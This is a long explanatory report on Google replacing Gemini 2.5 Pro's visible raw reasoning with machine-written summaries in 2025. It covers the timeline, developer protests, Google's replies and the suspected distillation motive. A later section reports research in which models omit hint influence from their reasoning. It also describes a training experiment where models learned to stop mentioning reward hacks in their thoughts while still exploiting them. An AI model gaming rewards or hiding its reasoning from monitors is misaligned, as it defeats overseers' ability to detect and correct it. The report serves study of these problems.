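# Google's replacement of Gemini 2.5 Pro's visible reasoning with summaries

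## What did Google change in May 2025?

On 20 May 2025, Google stopped showing developers the full reasoning text of Gemini 2.5 Pro in Google AI Studio, its web tool for trying out Gemini models and prompts, and began showing a machine-written summary instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model released in experimental form on 25 March 2025, is what the industry calls a reasoning model or thinking model. Before answering the user, it writes a working text, often a long one, in which it restates the problem, tries out approaches and checks them.

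Google also began to send summaries through the Gemini API, which developers' software uses to send requests to the models. This gave developers more information, not less, because the API had returned no reasoning text since early in the year.

### Raw thoughts, and where people could read them

The working text is called raw thoughts, or the raw chain of thought. In an example from the mid-May 2025 version of Google Cloud's documentation page *Thinking*, a user asks for a summary of an article on quantum physics, a Spanish translation of the summary, and a list of the key entities in the translation. The model starts by listing the three tasks in order. It then works through them, collecting the article's main claims and drafting a list of the companies, people and technologies it expects to find. On a programming task, the raw thoughts might include a plan, some draft code and a correction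 to it, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. Google Cloud advised developers to read the raw thoughts when a prompt didn't work as intended, so that they could find and reword any step the model had misunderstood.

People could reach the same models in several ways, and the May change affected each differently. AI Studio is a tool for experimenting with the models by hand, and finished software uses them through the Gemini API. Vertex AI is Google Cloud's platform for business customers, with its own API and web console. The Gemini app is the consumer chatbot.

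| | Before 20 May 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Studio | Raw thoughts | Summaries |
| Gemini API | No reasoning text since January or February 2025 | Summaries, on request |
| Vertex AI | Reasoning text for some models, possibly already summarised | Summaries, on request |
| Gemini app | The model's reasoning | Summaries |

On 20 May 2025, Google began showing summaries in AI Studio instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro's detailed raw thoughts. A Google employee confirmed the change in *Massive Regression*, a protest thread that users had opened in Google's developer forum, writing that summaries had launched in AI Studio and the API "effective today at I/O", the company's annual developer conference. The model itself seems to have stayed the same. Google's API release notes list new previews of 2.5 Pro on 6 May and 5 June, with only a text-to-speech variant in between.

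The date of the app's change is less certain. The app had shown the reasoning of an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, since 5 February 2025, according to MacRumors' *Google Launches New Versions of Gemini, Including 'Thinking' Model* (2025). In the protest thread, a paying subscriber who relied on custom instructions in the app complained that the change had started rolling out "yesterday", which suggests that the app switched to summaries at about the same time as AI Studio. Logan Kilpatrick, a group product manager at Google, later confirmed there that the app now showed summaries and defended this as an improvement for consumers.

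Some Vertex AI customers may have lost access to raw thoughts in spring 2025, but the record is too unclear to say so with confidence. On 10 May, a programmer with the username Und3rf10w (2025), in *feat(providers/google): Add reasoning token output support*, proposed a change to the AI SDK, Vercel's widely used programming toolkit, so that it could pick up reasoning text from Gemini models. Und3rf10w found that Vertex AI returned such text for certain models. By 18 May, Vertex AI was rejecting the setting for reasoning text on 2.5 Pro, though Und3rf10w recalled that it had worked before. It is also uncertain whether the text Vertex AI had been returning was raw thoughts or summaries. Google Cloud's documentation from that month described a panel in the Vertex AI console as showing the "full thinking process", then a few paragraphs later called the contents of the same panel a "summarized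 thought process".

### When the API stopped returning raw thoughts

Developers had been able to get Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw reasoning through the API before May 2025, and Google did not remove it from the API and AI Studio together that month. The forum and Google's old documentation together give a fairly exact chronology. VentureBeat's report wrongly states that developers had never had access to the reasoning through the API. It also describes Google hiding the reasoning without distinguishing AI Studio from the API, which fits the common but mistaken account that Google removed it from both at once.

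Google's first reasoning model, the December 2024 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, sent its thoughts through the API by default. Google told developers to consider how much of this text to show their own users, since it could be "quite verbose". A new version, released on 21 January 2025, turned the thoughts off by default. Google's documentation from late that month, *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking*, shows that developers had to set a field named include_thoughts to true to receive them. Even this change caused some confusion. In the forum thread *Has the API changed in gemini-2.0-flash-thinking-exp-01-21*, a developer who had been comparing Gemini's reasoning with that of DeepSeek's R1, a rival model that shows its reasoning in full, gave up on Gemini and moved the work to R1.

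Then the setting stopped working. A developer opened another thread, *Thoughts are missing (CoT not included anymore)*, to report that the API had stopped returning thoughts that morning, although the same request had returned them the day before. Another developer had run 100 queries and received no thoughts. A Google employee reproduced the fault, asked colleagues about it, and reported that Google had decided to show thoughts only in AI Studio from then on. The employee added that the model still reasoned as before and that the arrangement was probably permanent. A list of related threads under a forum post by Lukas dates the last activity in this thread to 11 February 2025. The removal therefore happened between 21 January and 11 February, more than three months before the change in AI Studio. Google did not mention it in its release notes for those weeks.

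Gemini 2.5 Pro came out after that cut-off. VentureBeat's claim about access is therefore close to true for 2.5 Pro on the Gemini API, but false for the API in general. No evidence survives of the API returning readable raw thoughts from 2.5 Pro. Und3rf10w's tests in May fit this timeline. The API accepted a request for thoughts and counted the thinking tokens, the units of text in the raw thoughts, but returned none of the text. This surprised another programmer, because AI Studio displayed the thoughts and generated sample code that requested them.

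Kilpatrick gave the same history in *Massive Regression*, writing that the API had not included raw thoughts "for the last few months". Kilpatrick said Google had deliberately left them in AI Studio because they were useful to developers there. AI Studio was therefore the last place where developers could reliably read 2.5 Pro's raw thoughts, which partly explains why the protest was so strong.

### How a summary reaches the developer

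Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons in full whether or not anyone asks to see its reasoning. It takes in the prompt, writes its raw thoughts, and then writes its answer. A second model condenses the raw thoughts into a thought summary. *Gemini API I/O updates* (Basu Mallick, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025) describes a summary "with headers, relevant details and tool calls" but does not name the second model. A tool call is a step in which the model uses something outside itself, such as a search engine.

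The API always returns the answer, but it includes the summary only if the developer sets include_thoughts to true. The response arrives in parts, each labelled as thought or not. A sample program by Basu Mallick and colleagues uses these labels to print the summary and the answer under separate headings. Developers can also stream the response, receiving it piece by piece while the model is still working. The summaries then come in "rolling, incremental" instalments, according to Google's API documentation, *Gemini thinking*, as it stood on 24 May. Google bills for all the thinking tokens even though it sends only the summary, which became one of the protesters' complaints.

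Google kept the `include_thoughts` field and the label on the parts, but the field now returned summaries instead of the raw thoughts it had returned in January. In another forum thread, *Gemini Thinking 1-21 No Longer Returning Thoughts (API)*, a developer asked why the setting had no effect. A Google employee answered that the API no longer returned thoughts, then recommended the same setting on a newer model to get a summary.

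A summary can look much like the raw thoughts it replaces. A later edition of Google Cloud's *Thinking* includes one for the equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0, under the heading "My Thought Process for Solving the Quadratic Equation". It describes looking for two numbers that multiply to 4 and add up to 4, rejecting 1 and 4, settling on 2 and 2, and confirming the solution x = −2 by three further methods. The text is in the first person and includes a false start. A reader who did not know that a second model had written it could easily mistake it for the raw thoughts, and cannot check what the second model left out.

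### Thought signatures

At about this time, Google also added thought signatures. A thought signature is an encrypted form of the model's reasoning. A developer's software can store it and send it back to the model, but nobody outside Google can read it. Some developers were interested in thought signatures as a possible substitute for the raw thoughts.

A signature lets a model keep its earlier reasoning when it has to call on the developer's own program. Suppose a model planning a trip reasons about the route, then pauses and calls the program for a weather forecast. The program looks up the forecast and sends it back in a new request. By default, the early Flash Thinking models did not carry their thoughts from one turn of a conversation to the next, so a model in this position would have had to work from the visible conversation alone, without the reasoning that led to the call. With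 a signature, the program sends that reasoning back along with the forecast, and the model can continue from where it stopped.

Google's *Thought signatures* tells developers to return a signature "exactly as received". The 3 June 2025 edition of Google's *Gemini thinking* bars them from joining signatures together and requires them to keep the parts of the response that carry signatures in their original order. It also describes signatures and summaries as separate features, either of which works without the other. A signature therefore keeps the model's reasoning intact over several requests, but a developer cannot read it to find out why an answer went wrong.

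### How Google announced the change

Google presented summaries as a gain in openness. *Gemini 2.5*, its main I/O post on the Gemini models, appeared on 20 May and introduced summaries in the Gemini API and Vertex AI "for more transparency". Google wrote that it hoped a structured format would make the models' behaviour easier to understand and debug. That passage does not mention AI Studio. On the same day, Mat Velloso, the Google vice president in charge of AI tools for developers, published an overview of the conference, *Building with AI*. Velloso (2025) listed summaries under "Better transparency and control" and noted that they were available across the 2.5 models, but did not mention that they had replaced anything.

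The first Google post to acknowledge the replacement came on 23 May, three days after users noticed it. Basu Mallick and colleagues wrote, in one sentence at the end of their paragraph on the API, that the raw chain of thought in AI Studio "has also been updated with the new thought summaries", which understates the change. The claim of more transparency was fair for people who used only the Gemini API, since they had no view of the reasoning before, but people who worked in AI Studio got less transparency. Google's posts of 20 May didn't warn them of this. The release notes for that day cover video clipping and a music model but don't mention the summaries or the loss of the raw thoughts.

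Most of the evidence points to 20 May as the date summaries launched in the API. The Google employee in the protest thread gave that date for both AI Studio and the API, Basu Mallick and colleagues published working code for the feature on 23 May, and by 24 May the documentation covered it, labelled "experimental". In a thread of 27 May, Kilpatrick described summaries in the API as having just rolled out. Taken literally, that would put the launch a week after the conference, but he was probably promoting a feature that was a week old. Thought signatures may really have been new that week, since they are missing from the documentation of 24 May and present in the edition of 3 June.

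## What did developers lose, and do their objections hold?

Most of the evidence about what developers lost comes from the protest thread *Massive Regression*, whose opening post drew 107 likes. The thread is fairly good evidence of how people had been using the raw thoughts, but not of how many Gemini users did so. Its contributors were self-selected, nearly all used pseudonyms, and some urged others to cancel their subscriptions. Besides software developers, they included subscribers to the consumer app and people who used Gemini for writing or brainstorming. A few thought hiding the thoughts was a sensible decision for Google.

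### What people used the raw thoughts for

Many users had read the raw thoughts to find where the model went wrong. One wrote in *Massive Regression* that the thoughts "extremely often" revealed a wrong assumption that the prompt should have ruled out. Sometimes the model had made it because the user left out crucial context. The answer often didn't show the assumption. Another user learned from the thoughts that the model had failed to process a document, although the answer read as if it had succeeded.

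Before the change, users reworded their prompts and watched how the thoughts changed. Several said they could no longer do this for system instructions, the standing instructions that apply to a whole conversation. Some had written instructions on how the model should organise its reasoning, and now had no way to see whether it followed them.

Reading the thoughts as they appeared also saved time. Gemini 2.5 Pro could think for several minutes, and a user who spotted a misunderstanding in the first few lines could stop it and edit the prompt. One user would ask for 200 candidate ideas, a rating of each and a final top ten. The candidates used to appear in the thoughts within seconds, but after the change the user waited up to five minutes for anything useful. A user who reads the summary as it arrives can still stop a bad run if the mistake appears in the summary.

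Other users valued the thoughts because they bluntly pointed out flaws in the users' work, whereas Gemini's answers flattered them. One described typical thoughts in which the model wrote that the user was clearly wrong, then decided to stay polite and offer praise. Users could take the first remark as a reason to reconsider, but the summaries left it out.

The thread has less detail on agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps with tools. One developer said the thoughts had "helped enormously" in tuning agents. Another used the thoughts during long tasks to check whether thousands of tokens of earlier work were still useful or were failed attempts worth deleting from the conversation.

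The clearest account of a commercial consequence came from a developer whose team ran applications built on language models. The team had used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model from Anthropic, for difficult new tasks, then switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro after its release in March. It now planned to switch back because, the developer wrote, refining a prompt without seeing the reasoning was like working blindfolded. The team would keep Gemini for tasks that needed no reasoning. It would also keep Gemini for tasks that Sonnet couldn't handle, but with thinking turned off and a prompt to reason step by step in the visible answer. The developer's post doesn't show whether the team carried out this plan.

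Many users found the summaries themselves vague, with little more in them than statements that the model had started or was finishing a task. A Google product manager replied in *Massive Regression* that the company had heard "a lot of valid feedback" about the summaries. One user made the more serious charge that they were often "just plain wrong" because the summarising model misread the raw thoughts. This is plausible, but the user gave no example, and anyone who sees only a summary can't compare it with the original.

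Several people also thought Gemini's answers had become worse, but the evidence for this is weak. The model itself seems not to have changed that day, and some of the same users were already unhappy with the 6 May version, so they may have blamed the summaries for an earlier decline.

### How a summary can hide a misread instruction

The loss could matter to a hypothetical developer who is building a tool that reports on a shop's sales. On 14 May, the developer tests a prompt that asks for all orders above £500 from the last quarter, excluding those from test accounts. The developer intends "last quarter" to mean January to March.

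The raw thoughts list two possible meanings of "last quarter", the previous calendar quarter and the past three months. The model uses the second, collects the orders from 14 February to 14 May, removes the test accounts and prints a list of customers and amounts, without dates. The summary, headed "Filtering the Orders", describes selecting orders above £500 from the requested period and excluding test accounts.

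A developer who can read the raw thoughts sees the wrong dates, adds the right ones to the prompt and runs it again. With only the summary, the developer may not notice the error. If the total looks wrong, the developer has to test the dates, the £500 threshold and the test accounts separately to find the cause. A longer summary might have kept the dates, but the summarising model has no information about what the developer meant by "last quarter", so it has no basis for ranking this detail above the others.

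### Kambhampati's argument against trusting the thoughts

These objections assume that the raw thoughts are related to how the model reached its answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor of AI at Arizona State University, questions that assumption. He told VentureBeat that most users can't understand the large amounts of text these models produce, and that DeepSeek R1 had written 30 pages of "pseudo-English" on a simple planning problem.

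Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) set out the full argument in *Position*. Developers typically train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers without checking the text that comes before them, so the training doesn't ensure that this text is valid reasoning. The models have also learned from human writing to produce phrases such as "aha" and "wait a minute", whether or not these mark any change in how the model is working. A reader who finds the text convincing may therefore be responding to its style.

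The main evidence comes from mazes, where a program can check every step. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through a 30-by-30 grid. Their training data paired each maze with its solution and a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had found it. The trained models wrote a similar record before giving each path, and the researchers checked whether that record was a valid A* search. The models often gave a correct path after an invalid record.

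The researchers then trained other models on swapped records, pairing each maze with the record of a search through a different one. These models did about as well as those trained on the correct records, and better on types of maze not in the training data. Further reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, made the solutions more accurate without consistently making the records more valid. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. They suggest that the models benefit from a consistent pattern in the text, regardless of what the text means.

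The length of the text was also a poor guide to effort. A model trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long text and then failed on a grid with no walls, where A* needs almost no search.

Kambhampati and colleagues report similar results for ordinary language. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on questions they could break into checkable parts. The models often gave right answers after wrong intermediate steps. Models trained on wrong steps paired with right answers outperformed those trained on right steps.

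These experiments show that a model can benefit from writing text that makes no sense as reasoning, but not that Gemini's thoughts about a developer's prompt were unconnected to its answer. The maze models had only half a billion parameters and learned from artificial records, and Valmeekam and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to check the reasoning of large models such as R1 in the same way. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may make sense as reasoning, but argue that this may be accidental and that users can't rely on it when deciding whether to trust an answer. They exclude tool calls from the argument, which matters for developers tuning agents, because a search or a program run has effects outside the model that people can check.

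The argument does not support replacing raw thoughts with summaries. Kambhampati told VentureBeat that summaries would probably be easier to follow, but compared them to the tidy solution a teacher shows the class after many false starts. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a user study in which both raw thoughts and summaries made people more likely to accept wrong answers than seeing the answer alone. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), which appears to cover the same study, reports that participants who saw a summary judged 58.5% of the answers correct, and that 43.6% of those answers were wrong. They therefore wrongly accepted about a quarter of all the answers they saw. These figures depend on how many wrong answers the researchers included, so they don't give an error rate for Gemini users. Participants also couldn't check the answers themselves, whereas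 developers often can.

### How often the thoughts leave out what mattered

Other researchers have measured faithfulness, meaning how far a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer. They usually ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

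*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this method to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint that pointed to wrong answers. In 41,832 runs, the hints changed the models' answers 10,276 times. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for the least faithful model to 89.9% for the most faithful. Young also describes an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which found much lower rates of 39% for DeepSeek R1 and 25% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model the production team planned to return to. Even a model's full reasoning can therefore leave out something that affected its answer.

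The exact percentages deserve little weight. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek R1, nearly double what Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A second method of classifying the same responses raised Young's overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%.

Young's results partly support the users who valued the thoughts for their bluntness. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hints in about 87.5% of the models' thoughts but only 28.6% of their answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Thoughts can contain important information that the answer omits, as the users said. But the models acknowledged social pressure less often, even in their thoughts. They mentioned the hint 53.9% of the time when it was a Stanford professor's opinion, and 35.5% of the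 time when it was that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. A user checking whether the model had deferred to someone's opinion would often have found no sign of it in the thoughts.

None of these figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Young mentions an earlier test that included Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but the test used only one kind of hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) also found that reasoning models mention such influences significantly more often.

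Some researchers think the method itself is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and warns that searching for particular words can mislead. Its experiments used small models that were not trained as reasoning models, so they provide little direct evidence about Gemini. The objection is still reasonable, because an account that omits a hint is incomplete but may otherwise be accurate.

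### How training can make the thoughts less informative

How much the thoughts reveal also depends on how a company trains its model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes an experiment on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. Google tested the risk that, if the scoring takes the model's thoughts into account, the model learns to stop mentioning its hacks while continuing to use them.

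This seems to have happened. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's thoughts didn't mention 11.2% of its reward hacks at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its thoughts. In a comparable run "after thought visibility was removed", presumably from the scoring system, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google took this as evidence that pressure on the thoughts had caused the decline.

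Google analysed a small training run outside any production model, so the percentages don't describe the Gemini models that developers use. Models can also leave hacks out of their thoughts without such pressure. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward, the models mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

### Why debugging needs less than an explanation does

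The raw thoughts can be useful for debugging even if they don't faithfully explain an answer. In the sales example, the developer reads that the model chose the wrong dates, corrects the prompt and checks the new list. If the list is right, the clue was useful, whatever else influenced the model, and if it's still wrong, the developer has lost a minute or two. Young cites a similar argument by Baker and colleagues, who think monitors can learn a lot from a model's reasoning even when it isn't fully faithful.

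Someone who reads the thoughts to decide whether to trust an answer usually has no such test. A mistake in the thoughts is a reason to investigate, but the answer may still be wrong if they contain none. Omissions from the thoughts can also be highly selective. In a study of 445 logic puzzles that Young describes, DeepSeek R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

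Developers who used the thoughts to find wrong assumptions and revise prompts have a strong objection, because they could check whether acting on the thoughts improved the results. Users who found criticism in the thoughts that the answer left out also have a strong objection, since they could examine the supposed flaw themselves. People who read the thoughts to learn or collect ideas have a good case too, because an idea can be useful even if it played no part in the answer.

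The subscriber who wanted to see that the model was following custom instructions could not have confirmed it from the thoughts alone, because a model can restate an instruction in its thoughts and still ignore it. The subscriber would have had to check the answer anyway. Users who believed that the raw thoughts showed what the model "truly thinks" were also claiming too much. It is unclear how much time developers lost, because the thread contains anecdotes but no comparison of debugging with and without the raw text.

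### Paying for text that nobody outside Google can read

The billing complaint doesn't depend on whether the thoughts are faithful. A September 2026 copy of Google's documentation gives token counts for an example response to a short logic puzzle about which of three people lives in which coloured house. The model produces 171 tokens of answer and 297 of thinking. Google bills for all 468, so thinking accounts for about 63% of the billed output. The proportion varies between requests.

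One protester argued that hiding the thoughts "removes all accountability" for billing. This is slightly overstated, since the API reports how many thinking tokens the model used. But without the text, developers can't check Google's count. Kambhampati and colleagues raise the same concern about OpenAI and Anthropic, which also charge for reasoning they don't show. Developers using the Gemini API, however, already had this problem before the May change.

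Developers can limit the length of a response, but the limit includes thinking tokens. If the model reaches it while still thinking, the API returns a truncated or empty answer, and Google still charges for the thinking.

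## How did Google explain the change, and did it leave out a reason?

Google's staff replied to the protesters at least four times in the forum between 20 May and early June 2025. They agreed that developers had good uses for the raw thoughts and explained what they liked about the summaries, but they never said why Google had removed the raw thoughts from AI Studio. Many users concluded that Google wanted to prevent distillation, in which competitors would train their own models on Gemini's raw thoughts to gain some of its abilities.

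### The first three replies

The Google employee who confirmed the change on 20 May also asked users in *Massive Regression* what they used the raw thoughts for. One user complained that Google had asked why people wanted the feature only after removing it. That complaint received 38 likes, and the employee's post received one.

Google's staff were more candid in their next reply in *Massive Regression*, conceding that the summaries lacked the "depth and nuance" developers needed, especially for debugging prompts and checking the model's assumptions. They also wrote that they were excited to return summaries through the API for the first time. A user later remarked that everyone from Google seemed "excited" about this, although developers had asked for the raw thoughts in the API, not summaries.

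The third reply came from a product manager for the Gemini API. It was the 84th post in *Massive Regression*, and the 96th dates from 31 May, so it appeared no later than that day. The product manager gave no name but invited users to write to three accounts on X. Two belong to colleagues the product manager mentioned, Kilpatrick and Vishal Dharmadhikari. The third, @shresbm, almost certainly belongs to Shrestha Basu Mallick, the lead author of Google's 23 May post about the API.

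The product manager admitted that Google's slow replies could look like "radio silence" and promised developers early notice of future changes, but gave much less explanation for the summaries. In *Massive Regression*, the product manager wrote that product teams sometimes have to weigh "a lot of pros and cons", without naming any, and that users could help Google find the right amount of detail. Several people took this as a refusal. One asked for "a concrete reason" why Google couldn't offer a switch between summaries and raw thoughts. Another wanted a plain no so they could stop waiting and run a model locally.

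### Kilpatrick's reply

Kilpatrick's reply was the longest and most informative. It was the 103rd post, so he wrote it on or after 31 May. He described improvements to the 6 May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as still under way, which suggests he wrote it before Google released the next version on 5 June. VentureBeat quoted the post and attributed it to him.

In *Massive Regression*, he agreed with users that the value of the raw thoughts was "clear" and said it seemed reasonable to want them in the API as well. He was still excited about summaries because the API had been returning no reasoning, and developers could now use software to collect summaries from many requests and examine what the model was doing. He accepted that this would not help with every use, and said Google had labelled the feature experimental to learn where the summaries fell short.

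Kilpatrick told users who blamed the summaries for worse answers that a summary was "purely cosmetic", because it comes after the reasoning and does not affect it. This is convincing for a single answer but less certain for a longer conversation. One user who had been splitting tasks into two prompts reported in *Massive Regression* that the second prompt no longer worked, because the summary left out information the model needed. If the model had been receiving the raw thoughts with the second prompt, replacing them would have changed its input. The user described no test, however, and Kilpatrick did not discuss the case. His phrase also covered only the effect on the model, not on people who had been using the thoughts to debug their prompts.

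Kilpatrick did give a reason for the change in the Gemini app. He said Google was building the app as a universal assistant, very few of its users read the thoughts, and summaries would suit them better as models did more work in a single response. He gave no figure for how many users read the thoughts, but it's plausible that few users of a consumer chatbot would. His reason doesn't explain the change in AI Studio, whose users are largely developers.

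Kilpatrick wrote that bringing the raw thoughts back to AI Studio was "something we can explore". In *Massive Regression*, a user immediately asked why Google had now removed them if, as Kilpatrick wrote, it had kept them in AI Studio for developers, and why it didn't at least offer a switch. Kilpatrick's post doesn't answer either question.

He did give developers a reason to expect the subject to return, saying he could "easily imagine" raw thoughts becoming a "critical requirement" of all AI systems as models do more during their reasoning, including using tools. Developers would need them for observability and tracing, which means following what a system does at each step to find where it failed. An agent that searches the web, edits files and runs programs before it answers has many more places where an error can start than a chatbot does. He recommended the new thought signatures to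 developers whose programs relied on thoughts during tool calls.

In a separate forum thread on 27 May, Kilpatrick also acknowledged that people wanted the full thoughts and mentioned a plan to give developers control over the summarisation.

### Why developers were already asking for notice

The promise of early notice was partly a response to an earlier dispute. Google puts dates in the names of its preview models, so "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" was the version of 25 March. Many developers assumed that a dated name would always refer to the same model, and tested their prompts against that model. On 6 May, Google released a new preview, 05-06, and began redirecting requests for 03-25 to it. Kilpatrick told developers that "no action is required to use the improved model", according to an announcement quoted by a user in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?*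 (2025).

Some developers did not consider the May version an improvement. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a protest thread about the switch, one developer reported that their company's internal tests were now failing in many cases and that responses took much longer. Another had spent a long time preparing the March version to compare legal texts, and said the switch broke that work. Others had to rewrite their system instructions to recover some of the old behaviour. The thread's author cited a public test of how well models understand long works of fiction, on which the March version had scored 90% with 120,000 tokens of text and the May version had scored much lower. The main demand was for a policy on whether a dated name guaranteed a fixed model.

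The redirection was easy to miss. According to a later part of *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one developer spent hours looking for a fault in the code before noticing that a request for 03-25 had produced a response labelled 05-06. The redirection also did not apply everywhere. A free experimental version from March was exempt until Google paused free API access to 2.5 Pro, citing high demand. Vertex AI also kept the March preview. The thread's author established this by sending requests to the different versions with a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero, settings that make a model's output as repeatable as possible. The output of the March preview on Vertex AI matched that of the experimental March model and differed from the May version's.

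Google announced the switch on its developer blog, so protesters exaggerated when they called it silent. But the announcement came with the new model, so developers had no time to test their software first. Techzine also reported the complaint that Google had replaced a model without notice. According to the protest thread's updated title, Google took eight days to reply formally. Google removed the raw thoughts from AI Studio only two weeks after the switch, again without warning.

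### What Google promised

Google's staff expressed very different degrees of certainty about what they would do, and only the product manager used the word "commit".

| Statement | Made by | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Google will give developers early notice "if we are switching anything" | API product manager | Commitment |
| Google will publish clear guidelines on endpoint stability when it releases the stable models | API product manager | Commitment |
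| Google will keep improving the summaries and see how to "expose more" | Kilpatrick | Intention |
| Google will give developers control over summarisation | Kilpatrick | Intention |
| Google could bring raw thoughts back to AI Studio | Kilpatrick | Possibility |
| Wanting raw thoughts in the API seems reasonable | Kilpatrick | Possibility |
| Raw thoughts may become a critical requirement of all AI systems | Kilpatrick | Prediction |

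An endpoint is the address a developer's software sends requests to, and the stability guidelines were meant to define what Google could change behind it. Neither commitment required Google to restore anything. The first would still allow another change like the one in AI Studio, as long as Google warned developers beforehand.

Nobody at Google promised to bring back the raw thoughts. Kilpatrick set no date for exploring the idea and no conditions for going ahead with it. He presented his prediction about the whole industry as something he could imagine, not as a plan for Gemini. Some users were more hopeful than his wording justified. One thanked him and looked forward to seeing the raw thoughts again "someday soon", while another congratulated Google on "lowering expectations". VentureBeat suggested that Google might add a "developer mode" with the raw thoughts, but this was the outlet's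 own idea.

In mid-June, when Google released the stable version of 2.5 Pro, its managers again discussed giving developers notice of changes, this time in a live audio discussion on X. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini models, said Google released previews to learn from developers, who found both strengths and faults that its internal tests had missed. According to a transcript posted by simonw (2025), she said Google was trying to be more cautious, so that it didn't "just hot swap the model" under people building on it. This was softer than the product manager's commitment, because Doshi described a balance Google was still trying to find. She was more definite about the stable model, which Google planned to support for a year. The speakers took questions on prices and future models, but nobody mentioned the raw thoughts.

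By then Google had told developers when it would retire the 6 May preview. It postponed that date after they objected in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 deprecation notice* (2025).

### Did Google want to prevent distillation?

One of the first users to suggest distillation as the reason argued in *Massive Regression* that Google couldn't have misjudged its users so badly by accident. OpenAI already showed summaries instead of its models' raw reasoning, and the user believed both companies wanted to keep the text from competitors. Other protesters accepted the motive and proposed compromises. Google could show the raw thoughts in AI Studio but not in the API, allow each developer a few raw requests a day, or show raw thoughts only to customers who had proved their identity. One user in *Massive Regression* doubted that better summaries could satisfy both Google and developers, because any detail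 that helped a developer would also help a competitor.

Kambhampati made the same connection when he told VentureBeat that a competitor could use reasoning traces, another name for raw thoughts, to train a smaller and cheaper model. This is compatible with his doubts about whether the traces explain anything, since his maze experiments suggest that text can be useful for training without being faithful. His "cynical explanation" for OpenAI's original decision to hide the reasoning of its o1 and o3 models was that people would have noticed how incoherent it was. That explanation fits Google less well, because Gemini's users had been reading its raw thoughts for months and many of the protesters praised their clarity.

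Google's clearest statement on the subject came nine months after the change, in a security report of 12 February. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes unauthorized distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. During 2025, Google had found companies and researchers around the world trying to copy its models' abilities, and Gemini's reasoning was a common target. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to obtain the full reasoning. The range of questions suggested to Google that the campaign aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google detected the campaign as it happened and believed it had protected its internal reasoning traces.

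Google therefore regarded the raw thoughts as valuable property by early 2026, and knew that others wanted them. Google Threat Intelligence Group also noted that users typically receive summaries of the reasoning, but did not say that Google had introduced them to prevent copying, or discuss the decision of May 2025. The campaign is therefore weak evidence about that decision. It may also have been a consequence of Google's policy rather than a cause, because people only need to coax a model into revealing its reasoning once a company has hidden it.

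Other developers had similar concerns. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body co-founded by Google, called the use of models' written reasoning one of the most urgent forms of distillation. The Forum was concerned about safety as well as property, because someone who copies a model's abilities may not copy its safeguards.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, also treats distillation as a safety problem and devotes a section to protecting exact reasoning traces. It includes a direct test of whether summaries make copying harder. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, OpenAI trained "student" models on coding and defensive security tasks, some with another model's exact reasoning and others with high-level summaries of it. After fine-tuning on these texts and a small amount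 of reinforcement learning, the students given the exact reasoning performed better.

This result is evidence against the user's view that a summary could not help developers without helping competitors equally. A summary can lose some of its value as training material and still be useful to a developer. The result also makes the suspected motive more credible, because replacing raw thoughts with summaries would give Google some protection. But OpenAI ran the test more than a year after Google's change, with its own models and on a narrow set of tasks, and it has an interest in justifying its decision to hide reasoning. The result does not show what Google's managers knew or intended in May 2025.

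O'Shei, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that exact reasoning helps people copy a model but thinks companies should show it anyway. Users pay for the text, and in a long automated task it often gives the first sign of a problem. Without it, O'Shei argues, a faulty agent may run for longer before anyone stops it. Kilpatrick had expected agents to make raw thoughts more necessary for the same reason. As models improve, their reasoning becomes more useful to both the developers who supervise them and the competitors who want to copy them, which may strengthen the arguments for both showing and hiding it.

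Hiding the reasoning does not end distillation. In December 2026, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that Chinese developers were rushing to copy Google's latest Gemini models. Its sources, described as having direct knowledge of the matter, said that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently made their own models harder to copy. Google's API was still returning only summaries that September, so competitors evidently found Gemini worth copying even without openly published raw thoughts. This makes Google's fear of copying look well founded, but also suggests that summaries alone offered limited protection.

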